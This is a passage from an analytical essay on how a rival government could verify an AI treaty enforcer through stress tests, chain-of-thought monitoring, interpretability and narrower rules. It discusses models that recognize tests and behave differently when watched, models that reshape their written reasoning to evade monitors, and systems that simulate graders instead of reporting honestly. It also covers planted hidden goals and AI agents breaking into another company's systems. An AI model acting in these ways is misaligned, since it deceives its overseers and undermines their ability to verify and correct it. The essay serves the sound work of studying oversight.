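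An enforcer might not have a world model of the required kind. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove that any agent able to achieve a wide enough range of multi-step goals must have learned a world model. They also give a procedure for recovering an approximation of that model from the agent's choices. The procedure repeatedly offers the agent two incompatible goals, and the agent's choice shows which one it is more likely to achieve.

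The proof does not cover agents that aim only at the immediate result of their next action. Richens and colleagues show that even a perfect agent of this kind need not reveal anything about how its world works. An enforcer that had learned to classify one dispute at a time might be such an agent.

The guarantee is also weak for rare events. If an agent performs perfectly on goals of up to 51 steps, the formula still allows its model to be wrong by up to 10 percentage points about the probability of an event that happens 50% of the time. For an event with a probability of 1%, the allowed error is about 2 points, which is twice the probability itself. A system can therefore be very competent in ordinary conditions and still have a poor model of the rare events that lead to crises. The proof also assumes that the environment's rules don't change over time.

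### Forecasting rare bad rulings

If the enforcer rules unacceptably on a dispute in only one run out of 1,000, a single test run will almost certainly miss the problem. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) developed a method for predicting such rare failures. They estimate, for each question in a small test, the probability that the model's answer shows some unwanted behaviour. They then extrapolate from the ten highest probabilities to the highest probability that a much larger set of questions would contain.

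The extrapolation relies on a regularity in extreme values. Suppose the rival runs the enforcer many times on each of 1,000 disputes. The worst 1% of disputes each produce a bad ruling with a probability of at least 1 in 10,000 (10^−4), and the worst 0.1% with a probability of at least 1 in 1,000 (10^−3). The size of the exponent therefore shrinks by a quarter, from 4 to 3, when the number of disputes grows tenfold, from 100 to 1,000. If it keeps shrinking by the same proportion, as the method predicts, it will be 2.25 for 10,000 disputes and about 1.69 for 100,000. The worst of 100,000 disputes should then produce a bad ruling about 2% of the time, even though the 1,000 tested disputes may have produced none in their first runs.

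Jones and colleagues tested the method on 100,000 generated requests for instructions on making dangerous substances, and on other behaviours, such as seeking power. When they used 900 requests to forecast the highest risk among 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across all the sizes they tried, 72% of forecasts were that close. The forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method.

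This would be a useful warning system for a rival, especially against an opponent that searches for the worst case. But if a forecast of 0.4% might be wrong by a factor of ten, the true figure could be 4%, far above the threshold in the example. The method also needs an agreed test for a bad ruling, which is harder to write than a test for whether an answer explains how to make chlorine gas.

Jones and colleagues assume that the test questions and the later questions come from the same distribution. Their 100,000 requests met this assumption because a model wrote them all in response to the same kind of prompt. The method can forecast how the enforcer would rule in the rarest of many similar disputes, but it does not cover disputes of a new kind. They also assume that opponents don't adapt their requests to the model's earlier answers, but a determined government would.

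### Stress tests, tribunals and secret cases

*Treaty-Following AI* offers the simplest practical proposal, which is to have negotiators stress-test the agents until the negotiators agree on the agents' readings of the treaty. On this view, it is enough that governments can predict those readings and find no sign of bias, even if they don't know whether the agents reason as a lawyer would.

Retesting an AI enforcer until negotiators accept its rulings creates a statistical problem. Negotiators who find a bad ruling will ask the developers to retrain the system, then test it again. If they reuse the old cases, good results may show only that the system has learned those cases. If they write new ones, they have to start counting from zero, because the earlier results came from a different system. Repeated attempts also make it more likely that a flawed enforcer will pass by luck. If each flawed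 version has only a 5% chance of passing and the developers submit 20 in turn, the chance that at least one passes is about 64%.

The need for agreement can also shrink the test, as it can the training set. The easiest way for the two governments to finish is to drop the cases they disagree on, but the untested share u would then contain the disputes most likely to cause trouble later.

A standing tribunal could put hypothetical cases to the enforcer and judge the answers itself, so neither government would have a veto. It could repeat this every year as technology produced new kinds of dispute. But the rival would have to trust the tribunal, and a panel of neutral experts may disagree about a case like that of the 5,000 agents. *Treaty-Following AI* points out that lawyers from different specialisms may favour different norms of international law, so the choice of members could decide which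 dispositions pass.

The tribunal would also have to avoid mistaking good writing for good legal analysis. *Treaty-Following AI* describes an experiment in which AI-written pleadings were submitted anonymously to an international law competition in 2025 and received average to superior scores. Judges praised the organization and clarity but found the substantive analysis deficient. Training on human approval can make a model more convincing without making it more accurate, so a tribunal that read only the finished rulings might approve an enforcer because its rulings were well written.

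Secret test sets would solve part of the problem with retraining. The rival could write several hundred disputes, keep them from the developers and run them only on its own copy. The enforcer could not have learned the answers, and the leader could not train it on those cases. To keep the set secret, the rival could report only whether the enforcer passed, but the leader might suspect that a "fail" was a bargaining tactic. One solution is for the rival to deposit sealed copies of the cases and its preferred rulings before the test and open a random sample afterward.

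A secret set of test cases written by people who did not draft the treaty also gives a rough idea of how much the drafters missed. Suppose the writers sort 750 cases into kinds and find that 30 kinds occur only once. The chance that their next case will be of an entirely new kind is then about 30/750, or 4%, by a standard statistical estimate. This is ten times the threshold in the example. The estimate applies only to the next case the same people would write, and real events may differ more from their earlier cases than that case would.

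Capable AI systems could write many more cases and search the treaty for gaps. This would probably uncover conflicts that human drafters had overlooked, and it should work better as models improve. *Treaty-Following AI* cites a study in which the models of the time could not reliably find hidden weaknesses in legal frameworks. A better searcher would lower u, but the governments still could not directly measure what it had missed.

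### Questioning a frozen copy

The rival can learn much more about an enforcer than about a human judge. A candidate for an international court will decline to say how they would rule in a future dispute, and would tire long before answering 10,000 questions. They would also remember the earlier questions and might change their views. A frozen copy of the enforcer can answer all 10,000, including questions about future disputes. The rival can restore it to the same state before each question and change one fact at a time.

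In the case of the 5,000 agents, the rival could vary facts such as whether the agents share updates, whether hospitals are under attack, and whether the leader gave notice. Ten yes-or-no facts give 1,024 versions of the dispute, and running each 20 times takes only 20,480 runs. The results would show which facts change the ruling and which combinations lead to unexpected rulings. The rival could also swap the two governments' names throughout the file. If the ruling changed, the enforcer would be treating the governments differently for some reason other than the recorded facts.

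This kind of experiment gets around part of the limit that Bellot and colleagues describe. Their observer watches an agent in one setting and has to infer what it would do in another, but a rival that owns a frozen copy can give it a file from the other setting and see how it rules. The rival therefore doesn't have to infer the ruling for any crisis it can describe fully. It is hard to know, however, which crisis to describe and which details to include. Thirty yes-or-no facts can be combined in more than a billion ways, and the fact that matters in the next crisis may not be among the thirty.

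Frozen copies would still be useful after the treaty is in force. When a crisis begins, both governments could describe it to their copies and learn the likely ruling within minutes, which would sometimes let them settle before the enforcer acted. But by then the rival would already have relied on the system, and the leader could use its own copy to find a version of events that would win. The answers would also be reliable only if the copies received the same evidence as the enforcer, including submissions the other side had not yet made.

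The tested copy has to match the enforcer in use. If the enforcer keeps learning from the disputes it decides, or if the parties update it to keep up with new technology, test results from the old copy will gradually become less informative. Freezing the enforcer avoids this, but its knowledge of the world will become increasingly outdated.

### Simulated crises and recognizable tests

In a written test case, the enforcer gets a finished set of facts, but real crises develop as governments react to each other and to its rulings. The parties could stage a simulated crisis, with officials playing the two governments and a copy of the enforcer ruling on events as they happen. The players might do things that test writers would not have thought of, and each side would see how the enforcer handles false reports, deadlines and threats.

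An exercise with human players takes days, so the parties could hold only a few. AI systems could play the governments thousands of times, but the crises would reflect the systems' predictions of how governments behave. In both cases, the designers decide which weapons, actors and accidents can appear. Simulations are good for finding bad rulings but provide only weak evidence of how common they will be.

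All these tests are also informative only if the enforcer behaves in a test as it would in a real crisis. Models can recognize some tests, and *Treaty-Following AI* lists the possibility that they then change their behaviour as an unsolved problem. It warns that a system could appear to follow a treaty when observed and break it otherwise. Even if its developer is honest, an enforcer may rule differently when it expects a score, like the version of Claude that misbehaved when a prompt said it would be graded. If that happened, every real crisis would be of an untested kind, and u would be 100%.

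Making the tests more realistic will help only up to a point. A good enforcer must be good at detecting fabricated evidence, since either government might fake an attack to excuse a breach. But all the evidence in a simulated crisis is fabricated, so the better the enforcer is at this, the more likely it is to notice that a simulated attack isn't real. It might also make the opposite mistake and treat a real but improbable crisis as an exercise.

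The parties could avoid the problem by letting the enforcer rule on real disputes for a trial period, without the power to impose anything. Jones and colleagues note that data from early use can partly correct for differences between tests and deployment, but not for later changes in the world. However, the trial would produce little evidence. With ten disputes a year, three years of clean rulings would put an upper limit of about 10% on the chance of a bad one, and the trial might not include a crisis.

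## What inspecting the system's reasoning and internal workings can show

Tests and trial periods show the rival only the enforcer's rulings. The rival could also examine how the enforcer reaches them, by reading the reasoning it writes before ruling or by studying the computations inside its network.

Most inspection tools check a model's present behavior, such as whether it is breaking a rule in its current task. The rival wants to know how the enforcer would rule under conditions that do not yet exist, which is harder to determine. An engineer can calculate how a bridge will behave under a load it has never carried because she knows which parts bear the weight and how strong they are. Inspection would have to give the rival comparable knowledge of the enforcer. For instance, it might show that the enforcer follows a treaty's literal text unless civilians are in danger, and that it would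 do so even in a dispute over a technology not yet invented.

### Whether written reasoning is faithful

A reasoning model's chain of thought is the series of steps it writes before it answers. It is "faithful" if the considerations in it are the ones that produced the answer. An enforcer might write that the leader's 5,000 agents are conducting one training run because they share updates, when the order of the two governments' submissions had decided the ruling. That chain of thought would be unfaithful even if the argument were legally sound.

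Researchers can't easily observe what produced an answer, so they often measure "monitorability" instead, which is how well a reader of a model's chain of thought can predict some property of its behaviour. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) applied six such tests to 12 models. In some tests, the question includes an added influence, such as a hint about the answer or a suggestion that favours the wrong moral judgment, and a second model has to detect it from the chain alone. In another, the second model has to identify which theorems the first is using to solve a problem. The second model never sees the final answer.

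A rival could copy this design by adding a line to a case file saying that the leader would retaliate against an adverse ruling, then checking whether the chain of thought mentions the threat whenever the line changes the outcome.

Results so far favour reading a system's chain of thought. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability*, which used 13 evaluations in 24 environments, found that this can be far more effective than monitoring only actions and outputs, and that longer reasoning is easier to monitor. An enforcer would rule rarely, so it could reason at length. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a joint statement by researchers from several AI companies and institutes, supports the method but warns that it misses some misbehaviour and may be fragile.

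*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) lists five conditions that must all hold for chain-of-thought monitoring to work, the last being that the monitor catches the harm. If each condition held 95% of the time, independently of the others, all five would hold only about 77% of the time.

### Explaining a ruling and predicting it

*Treaty-Following AI* requires only that governments can predict the agents' readings and find no sign of bias, which is a weaker standard than faithfulness. Under this standard, written reasoning that fails to explain a ruling can still be useful if it helps to predict the ruling.

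The difference matters most in new cases. Suppose the enforcer finds a breach in 50 test disputes in which agents share updates, and each time it writes that sharing makes them a single process. In all 50 disputes the agents also became much more capable, and that gain decided the rulings. The stated reason fits every result, so the rival concludes that sharing updates counts as a breach. Later, the leader's agents share updates that add nothing to their capability, and the enforcer finds no breach. It writes a different reason this time, and a monitor reading that reason would correctly predict the ruling a few seconds before it came, but the rival needed the prediction before it signed the treaty.

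Changing one fact at a time on a frozen copy of the enforcer can expose some false explanations. But the rival has to consider capability as an alternative explanation before it can separate the effect of capability from that of the shared updates. Asking the enforcer to describe its general method is less reliable. Deeks and Hollis found that ChatGPT described a textbook legal method that its own sources did not support.

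Training can make written reasoning more informative. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes a method that rewards a model's chains of thought for their "mutual information" with the answer, which is how much reading the chain reduces uncertainty about what the model will answer. The method needs no monitor or labelled examples. It improved monitorability in three models whose reasoning had become harder to monitor, and in other models it made the reasoning more relevant to the final answer. The governments should probably use something like it. However, the reward ties each chain only to the answer that follows it, and the rival also needs the reasons in one case to hold in the next.

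### How written reasoning changes as models develop

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) studies two indirect signs of how readable a model's reasoning will be. One is how much the model can do without writing any reasoning, because a system that can decide a case that way need not write down its reasons. The other is "controllability", or how well the model can change its written reasoning when told to.

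Models get better at silent reasoning, which is solving problems without writing out the reasoning, as pretraining improves their text prediction. Some changes to the network's architecture improve it further. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can increase controllability. OpenAI concludes that more intelligent systems will be harder to monitor through their chains of thought. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) collects further evidence that better text prediction reliably leads to more silent reasoning. For example, Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at silent reasoning than earlier Claude models, according to Lindsey.

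AI models have quickly become better at controlling their written reasoning. In March 2026, OpenAI described models' poor control over their reasoning as good news for monitoring. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’* reports later tests on reasoning chains of 750 to 1,250 tokens, in which GPT-5.5 Thinking followed instructions to modify its reasoning in 1.7% of cases, GPT-5.6 Sol in 16.1% and GPT-6 Astra in 60.9%. A system with this ability could use it to escape oversight. Even if it never tried to, inspectors would have less reason to assume that its written reasoning shows how it decides.

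These signs are imperfect. Across the 12 models in *The First Few Tokens Matter*, the relation between controllability and monitorability depended on which tests the researchers compared. Bakker and Anwar describe a method that may let developers recover some of what is lost, but they have not shown this for a treaty enforcer.

Honest developers can also damage the reasoning by accident. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) lists several ways this may happen, including graders seeing the chain of thought when they were supposed to score only the answer, and rewards for the answer shaping the chain because the same network writes both. OpenAI accidentally let graders see the chain while training some of its models, and investigated the consequences. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* judged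 that the company's evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern the accident would otherwise have caused. A rival would want a similar outside review for the enforcer, and would have to repeat it after every update.

### Looking inside the network

Interpretability is the study of a neural network's internal computations. When the enforcer processes a case file, each of its artificial neurons takes a numerical value. Inspectors with access to the parameters can record all of these values, but it is difficult to find out what they mean.

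The simplest tool is a linear probe. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* gives a toy example of a network with three neurons, whose average values are 0.8, 0 and 0.35 when it processes text about cats. Those numbers define a direction, and activity in that direction suggests that the network is processing something about cats. A rival could build a probe for "civilians are in danger" in the same way and test whether it responds when the enforcer processes a file about a hospital. But the probe would show only that the enforcer had represented the danger, not how much weight the enforcer would give it against the treaty's text.

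More ambitious researchers tried to map all of a network's concepts. In 2023 they found that combinations of neurons often correspond to recognizable ideas. According to Astral Codex Ten, the maps later proved less clear. Different teams obtained different maps of the same model, and a combination labelled "God" might respond to any vaguely awe-inspiring text. In December 2025, Nanda, Engels and colleagues announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that Google DeepMind's team had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to narrower problems where it could measure progress.

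Anthropic's team reported a similar change a year later. Lindsey wrote that fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, but that translating its internal activity into text is proving tractable. Anthropic already uses such translations to support monitors on its deployed models, although they are not yet reliable enough to be a main safeguard.

A translator that turns the network's internal activity into text could be very useful to the rival. If the enforcer's chain of thought discussed only the definition of a training run while the translation repeatedly mentioned the leader's likely retaliation, the rival would have found a consideration that the chain of thought left out. However, the network produces this activity only while it is processing a case. The translation can help the rival understand the enforcer's judgments in the cases it tests, and may suggest others to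 try, but it can't show how the enforcer would respond to a crisis that nobody has described.

A full account of the mechanisms would not have this limit, and one recent result makes such an account seem more achievable. *I Can See Everything* discusses a claim by the interpretability company Goodfire that neurons are much easier to understand than most researchers had thought. Goodfire estimates that in the language model Qwen3-32B, about 90% of neuron "poles" (roughly, the directions in which a neuron can respond) have one main function, 7% have two related functions, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. The essay calls this an important advance but rejects the conclusion that interpretability is nearly solved.

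An inspector who understood the enforcer's concepts well could anticipate some of its reactions to new technology. One of Goodfire's examples illustrates this. Researchers had long believed that a certain neuron in an image network responded to both cats and cars, a seemingly arbitrary pairing, but Goodfire's Nick Cammarata looked again and concluded that it responds to V shapes. Both descriptions fit the pictures of cats and cars, but only the second gives reason to expect a response to other V-shaped objects.

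The rival would also need to know how the enforcer combines its concepts into a ruling, and a list of neurons and what each one does would not show that. Understanding one part of a network well can even be misleading, as it would have been with the CoinRun agent. Its reward estimates pointed to the wall, but the agent ran straight through it.

### Searching for a planted goal

Researchers can check whether inspection finds a model's goals by planting one and asking others to look for it. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to give whatever answers its graders would score highly, even where the graders were wrong. Four teams who did not know this then investigated the model. The three with access to its parameters and training data discovered the goal, but the fourth, which could only question the model, did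 not.

This is encouraging for the rival and a strong argument for demanding the parameters, because an enforcer that has learned to rule as its graders tended to is the hardest kind to detect from its rulings. But the model had learned about the graders' errors partly from documents written for that purpose, which the teams could search. If an honestly built enforcer picks up a wrong goal by accident, no document will describe it. The enforcer may also have no single goal to find, only a mixture of tendencies that affects its rulings in rare combinations of facts.

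### Training a system to report what it knows

The governments could train the enforcer to answer questions about what it knows, instead of decoding the network themselves. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) examines whether such training reliably produces honest answers.

Friedl and colleagues represent the world as a set of variables connected by cause and effect. Developers can observe some of these variables, and the rest are "latent", or hidden from them. In one example, an AI receives measurements of temperature, rainfall and wind, and someone asks it whether the sun was shining. Nobody measured the sunshine, so the developers can't directly reward a correct answer. Friedl and colleagues call an answer honest if it gives the value that the AI considers most probable. An honest answer can be false, just as a referee who trusts linesmen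 who are right 99% of the time will sometimes make an honest mistake.

The proof depends on a condition called goal-environment ambiguity. Let U be the objective that the developers reward and U′ some other objective. A training environment is ambiguous between them if exactly the same ways of behaving are optimal for both under every set of conditions used in training. A system that pursues U′ perfectly everywhere will then also score perfectly on U throughout training, so its scores will show nothing wrong. If the training procedure may produce any system with perfect scores, it may produce this one, which will do badly by U wherever the two objectives require different behavior.

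For honesty, U rewards true answers and U′ rewards answers the graders would believe, so the two agree as long as the graders make no mistakes. Suppose the enforcer's training includes 4,000 factual questions, such as whether an attack on a hospital really happened, and the graders know every answer. An honest enforcer and one that simulates the graders would both answer all 4,000 correctly. If the leader then staged an attack that would fool the graders, the honest enforcer would report that it was staged, and the simulator would report that it was real.

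If the graders had instead been wrong about 40 of the 4,000 questions in a predictable way, the simulator would still get a perfect score, but the honest enforcer would lose 40 points. Friedl and colleagues prove that when evaluators make mistakes a system can learn to predict, every system that is optimal according to their feedback simulates the evaluators.

The theorem shows only that training with perfect feedback *may* produce a simulator. It gives no probability, so it rules out certainty that the system is honest, but not a high probability that it is. That could be enough for a rival that can tolerate a bad ruling in one crisis out of 250.

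Several of the proof's assumptions could also fail in ways that help the rival. The proof assumes that training does not favour one system over another when their scores are equally good, but real training has an inductive bias, which might favour honest answers or might equally favour simulation. The ambiguity would disappear if the evaluators made no mistakes in any situation, but no government could promise that. Friedl and colleagues also restrict the result to feedback based on the system's behaviour, and they suggest feedback from interpretability for future research. If inspectors could read the enforcer's beliefs directly, they could reward it for reporting them.

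A probe for "the attack is real" would need its own validation. Inspectors would probably develop it on cases where they knew the truth. In those cases the truth is the same as what a competent grader would believe, so the probe might be detecting either.

The theorem applies better to the enforcer's findings of fact than to its interpretations of the treaty. It assumes that the developers and the system share a set of variables and that each question refers to one of them. Whether an attack was staged is such a question, but whether 5,000 agents are conducting one training run may not be, because there may be no hidden fact for the enforcer to report.

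### Secrecy and the choice of tools

All this assumes that the rival can inspect the enforcer, and the leader has strong reasons to restrict that access. Even the written reasoning is often unavailable to outsiders. *Beyond Training* (2026) reports that OpenAI gave users of its reasoning models only summaries, and that some Anthropic models omitted the reasoning by default. A treaty could require the full text, but interpretability also requires the model's parameters. If the leader builds the enforcer from its best model, sharing them would give the rival the technology in which it is behind.

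*Treaty-Following AI* describes a general conflict between security and transparency, because monitoring a treaty may reveal sensitive information. AI companies guard even information far less revealing than their models' parameters. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*, they normally treat a measure of how well their models predict text as a trade secret. When OpenAI published its own figures in November 2026, its chief scientist acknowledged that they gave competitors a clearer picture of the company's position. Anthropic delayed training its next model partly to protect its parameters from theft, and Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* complains that no outsider can audit the delay's dates.

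Investigators can struggle to get access even when a company invites them in. Henry (2026), in *Unread, Not Unreadable*, recounts how the research organizations METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI after its AI agents broke into another company's systems. They had about 1,300 transcripts but could not question the main model involved. A rival state should expect less cooperation unless the treaty spells out its rights.

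Joint inspection could ease the conflict. Inspectors from both governments would work on one copy of the enforcer in a sealed facility and take away only the answers to agreed questions. Ten thousand yes-or-no answers contain at most 10,000 bits, while a model with 500 billion parameters of 8 bits each takes up 4 trillion bits. The answers therefore could not contain a usable copy, although they might reveal a valuable detail of the leader's methods. The arrangement would also slow the inspectors down, because interpretability researchers follow up surprising results with new questions, and the leader would have to approve each one.

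The rival also has to trust the tools. Tools supplied by the leader may miss what it wants to hide, and the leader will worry that tools supplied by the rival are copying its secrets. Published tools are easier for both to accept. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, released most of the datasets from OpenAI's tests of written reasoning, along with code for scoring the results, so either government could check them for faults.

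Each side could also build its own tools and run them in the sealed facility. If the two sets of tools gave the same results, that would be good evidence, unless both relied on the same published techniques and so missed the same things. A disagreement would be hard to resolve, and neither government could infer from it that the other was cheating, because honest research teams have produced different maps of the same model.

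The governments could compare their tools by each planting known leanings in practice models for the other to find. If a tool found all 20 planted leanings, the rival could be 95% confident that the tool misses no more than about 14% of leanings of that kind. Leanings that arise by accident may be harder to find, so the tool may miss a larger share of them.

A simpler way to avoid the secrecy problem is to build the enforcer from a model whose parameters are already public. Researchers anywhere could then study it, as Goodfire did with Qwen3-32B, and could do so for years before the treaty took effect. The enforcer might be less capable than the leader's best system, and anyone could search it for exploitable flaws. But the leader would probably hold a copy for verification anyway, so the rival would give up little by letting everyone else inspect it.

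## Whether narrower rules and weaker powers reduce the uncertainty

Tests and inspection leave the rival unsure how the enforcer would rule in some crises, so the governments could give the enforcer less to decide or limit what it can do after it rules. The fifth premise of the argument for doubt is that narrower rules would not remove the dependence on the enforcer's interpretive disposition. The premise does not cover weaker powers, which would leave that disposition unchanged but reduce the harm from a bad ruling.

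### Rules and standards

A traffic law can ban driving above 100 kilometres an hour, which lawyers call a rule, or ban driving at an unreasonable speed, which they call a standard. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, distinguishes the two by when their content is decided. Lawmakers decide what a rule forbids before anyone acts, while a court decides what a standard forbids afterwards, when it judges a particular drive. Rules usually take more work to create, but standards take more work to use, because drivers have to predict what a court will consider unreasonable and the court then has to decide. When people can easily find out how a rule applies to their plans, they are more likely to act as the law intends.

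Kaplow treats the amount of detail as a separate question. A speed limit that varies with the weather and the type of vehicle is complicated, but it is still a rule. Kaplow (1995) argues in *A Model of the Optimal Complexity of Legal Rules* that complex rules control behaviour better because they distinguish more kinds of it. They also take more effort to understand and apply, and some people will choose not to learn them.

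The example treaty's limit of 10^27 operations is a rule, but "training run" is unclear enough in the case of the leader's 5,000 agents that the enforcer would have to apply it as a standard. Training has already fixed how a frozen enforcer would apply that standard, so the governments could run a copy on thousands of invented disputes and write the rulings they both like into an annex. This would turn part of the standard into rules with little effort.

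That annex would cover only the disputes that someone had described in advance. Settling a question beforehand makes sense if it will come up often, but an unforeseen crisis may happen only once, and the drafters don't know which question to settle.

### Longer texts and agreed meanings

*Treaty-Following AI* argues that AI agents make much longer treaties practical because the agents can search large collections of documents quickly. This would weaken Kaplow's objection to complexity. The paper suggests that drafters could write separate obligations for individual military bases or data centres, close likely loopholes in advance, and add conditional rules for technologies that do not exist yet. Each part of the treaty could have its own rules of interpretation, and drafters could explicitly rank the obligations to settle conflicts between them.

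A good definition would settle the running example. If the treaty counted all processes that exchange parameter updates within a 30-day period as one training run, the 5,000 agents would be over the limit, and the enforcer would have no gap to fill. Ranking the limit against the duty to protect advanced models from theft could also settle the conflict between them, so the rival should want both kinds of clause.

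Governments may lack the time, staff or agreement to negotiate narrower rules, and *Treaty-Following AI* warns that longer texts can create new ambiguities and conflicts. A treaty with 200 clauses has 19,900 pairs of clauses that might conflict, and one with 2,000 clauses has almost two million. Software could check every pair, but not every combination of facts that might make two clauses conflict.

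### Rewording rules until readings agree

*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) tested whether better wording and prescribed methods of interpretation make AI judges more consistent. The researchers adapted 56 rules from the "constitution" Anthropic published for its Claude models. They then asked five openly available models whether chatbots' answers in 5,000 real conversations complied with those rules.

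The first comparison covered all 56 rules on 1,000 of the conversations. For 20 rules, at least one of the five models disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations. For two rules, including one that answers must "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", the share was above 85%. These figures make the disagreement look worse than it is, because one dissenting model is enough to break unanimity. If each model independently gave the less popular answer only 13% of the time, the five would disagree in about half of cases.

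He and colleagues then chose the five rules with the most disagreement and gave the models methods for reading them. They adapted the twelve methods from maxims American courts use, such as keeping to the words' ordinary meaning or favouring the reading that serves the rule's purpose. Across all 5,000 conversations, the models disagreed most, or nearly most, when they had no method to follow.

No method worked for every rule, though. Most of the twelve helped with a rule against making unsupported assumptions about the user, but only one removed more disagreement than it introduced for the rule about humanity's benefit. A treaty that prescribed a single method could therefore make some articles less predictable, so the governments would have to test methods article by article. Prescribing no method would not avoid the choice, because without instructions the models read most rules broadly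 and a few narrowly.

In the rewording experiment, a single model judged each conversation twelve times, once under each method. If p is the share of readings that find compliance, the disagreement score is −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p). It is 0 when all twelve readings agree and 1 when they split evenly. A smaller model learned to rewrite the rules through reinforcement learning. Its reward was weighted 80% on agreement among the readings and 20% on closeness to the original wording.

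When the rule "minimize overall threats to humanity" was reworded as "prioritize actions that reduce global risks and harm to humanity", its average disagreement score over the 5,000 conversations fell from 0.413 to 0.033. A conversation scores 0.414 when one of twelve readings dissents, so the original average is about what one dissent in every conversation would produce, and the new average is about what one dissent in 8% of conversations would produce. The scores of three other rules fell from between 0.317 and 0.345 to between 0.016 and 0.096.

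These small edits produced large improvements, and treaty drafters should copy the method. But the 5,000 conversations came from the same pool of everyday chats as those used for rewording, so they do not test the new wordings on unfamiliar kinds of case. The score also measures only agreement. A rule reworded so that nearly every answer complied would score close to zero without resolving any difficult cases, and many everyday chats have nothing to do with threats to humanity.

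He and colleagues warn that consistency does not guarantee faithfulness to the rulemaker's intent. They asked seven people to compare the old and new wordings, and most saw no substantial change of meaning in the versions the researchers selected. A different technique, which repeatedly prompted a model for new wordings and kept the one that caused the least disagreement, preserved meaning much less well. It turned "minimize long-term risks for humanity" into a requirement that every answer include an original song or rhyme promoting safety, since it is easy to agree on whether an answer contains a song.

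Diplomats might not notice a rewording that changed the treaty's focus from gains in capability to the number of operations, because it would look like a helpful clarification.

### Lists of triggers and responses

The governments could also replace general obligations with a list of triggers, each tied to a permitted response. For example, if the meters at a registered data centre recorded more than 10^27 operations of parameter updates within 30 days, the enforcer would disconnect that centre from the others for 48 hours. The enforcer could not invent a new sanction or excuse a breach out of sympathy. The rival could read the list and know every response the treaty allows.

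But the enforcer would still have to classify the facts. Each of the 5,000 agents uses the same chips to read network traffic and to learn from it, so the enforcer would have to decide which operations count as updates. Suppose the agents stop adjusting their parameters and instead write what they learn in a file they all consult. The group would become more capable without any computational process optimizing an agent's parameters. An enforcer that interpreted the treaty by its purpose might treat the file as part of the agents' parameters, while one that kept to the usual technical meaning would not. Either answer is an interpretation of the treaty, but the ruling would present it as a measurement, making it harder for the rival to challenge.

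The list would also give the leader a reason to choose the shared file. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, examines the related problem of what conditions should allow a treaty to loosen its limits on AI. Finke expects companies with money at stake to work hard to meet any such condition, whatever its purpose, and finds that less ambiguous conditions are generally less accurate. A cap on computation is fairly easy to state, but it leaves developers free to make progress with better data and algorithms. Limiting capabilities directly would come closer to what the parties care about, but nobody has a definition of capability levels that would withstand attempts to get around it.

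The 1922 Washington Naval Treaty, which Finke compares with an AI agreement, limited warships by measurable features such as displacement and gun diameter. It capped each cruiser at 10,000 tons but not the number of cruisers, and navies built many of about that size. Several parties later violated the treaty, some only in spirit and others outright.

Drafters can close each gap they find, but the leader chooses its conduct after reading the final text. Finke's careful attempt at an advance rule also leaves much of the content until later. Finke does not set the conditions for loosening the limits in advance, but recommends founding an organization to propose them during the treaty's first five years.

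### A default for doubtful cases

A default rule sets what the enforcer does when it can't tell what the treaty means. O'Keefe has suggested one for a hypothetical deal in which two leading AI companies share their profits and accept common safety measures. It would resolve any ambiguity in favour of more constraint on the companies and their AI agents. Under such a rule, the enforcer would presumably count the leader's 5,000 agents as one training run, and both governments could predict this before signing.

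The enforcer would have to recognize a doubtful case before applying the default. In the ABM dispute, officials on each side insisted that the treaty clearly supported their reading. The parties could test for doubt mechanically, by running each case 20 times and treating it as doubtful unless at least 19 runs agree. If each run has a 0.7 probability of finding a breach, the default would apply more than 99% of the time. But the default would never apply if the system gave the same unwelcome reading in every run.

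"More constraint" can also be ambiguous, because the enforcer is itself an AI agent that both governments rely on. The enforcer would have to find a breach if the default constrains the leader's agents, but could not cut the power if the default constrains the enforcer. If the limit conflicts with the duty to prevent theft, reading both strictly leaves the leader with no lawful option. The drafters could fix these particular problems by stating whose conduct the default constrains and which duty comes first.

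O'Keefe's two companies are roughly equal, so either might benefit from the clause, but a leader and a rival are unequal. Only the leader is likely to be near the limit of 10^27 operations, so a default towards constraint would resolve nearly every doubtful case in the rival's favour. An older maxim of international law, that a doubtful obligation should be read in the way that burdens a state least, would favour the leader almost as often. Freezing both sides' activities would not be neutral either. In an emergency it would hurt the leader, whose agents are under attack, and in quieter times it would preserve the leader's advantage.

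A biased default may still be worth agreeing to. The leader offers the enforcer to reassure the rival, and one way to do that is to accept that doubtful cases be decided against it. The rival would then need to know much less about how the enforcer reads vague terms. In return, the leader would probably ask for a higher limit or an emergency exception, and the wording of that exception could also be unclear.

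### Proof that the system acts only on stated conditions

Omohundro's *Regulating AGI* proposes "provable contracts", which would use mathematical proof to control what an AI system does. The parties write a constraint in a formal language such as Lean, whose statements a computer can check. To take an action, the AI must submit it with a proof that it satisfies the constraint. A separate program checks the proof and carries out the action only if the proof is valid.

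Nobody has to trust the AI that wrote the proof, because a program can check it. That program can be short. Omohundro's example has 708 lines of code, which experts from both governments could read in full. Some kinds of proof could also let the leader show that a computation ran as agreed without revealing its details.

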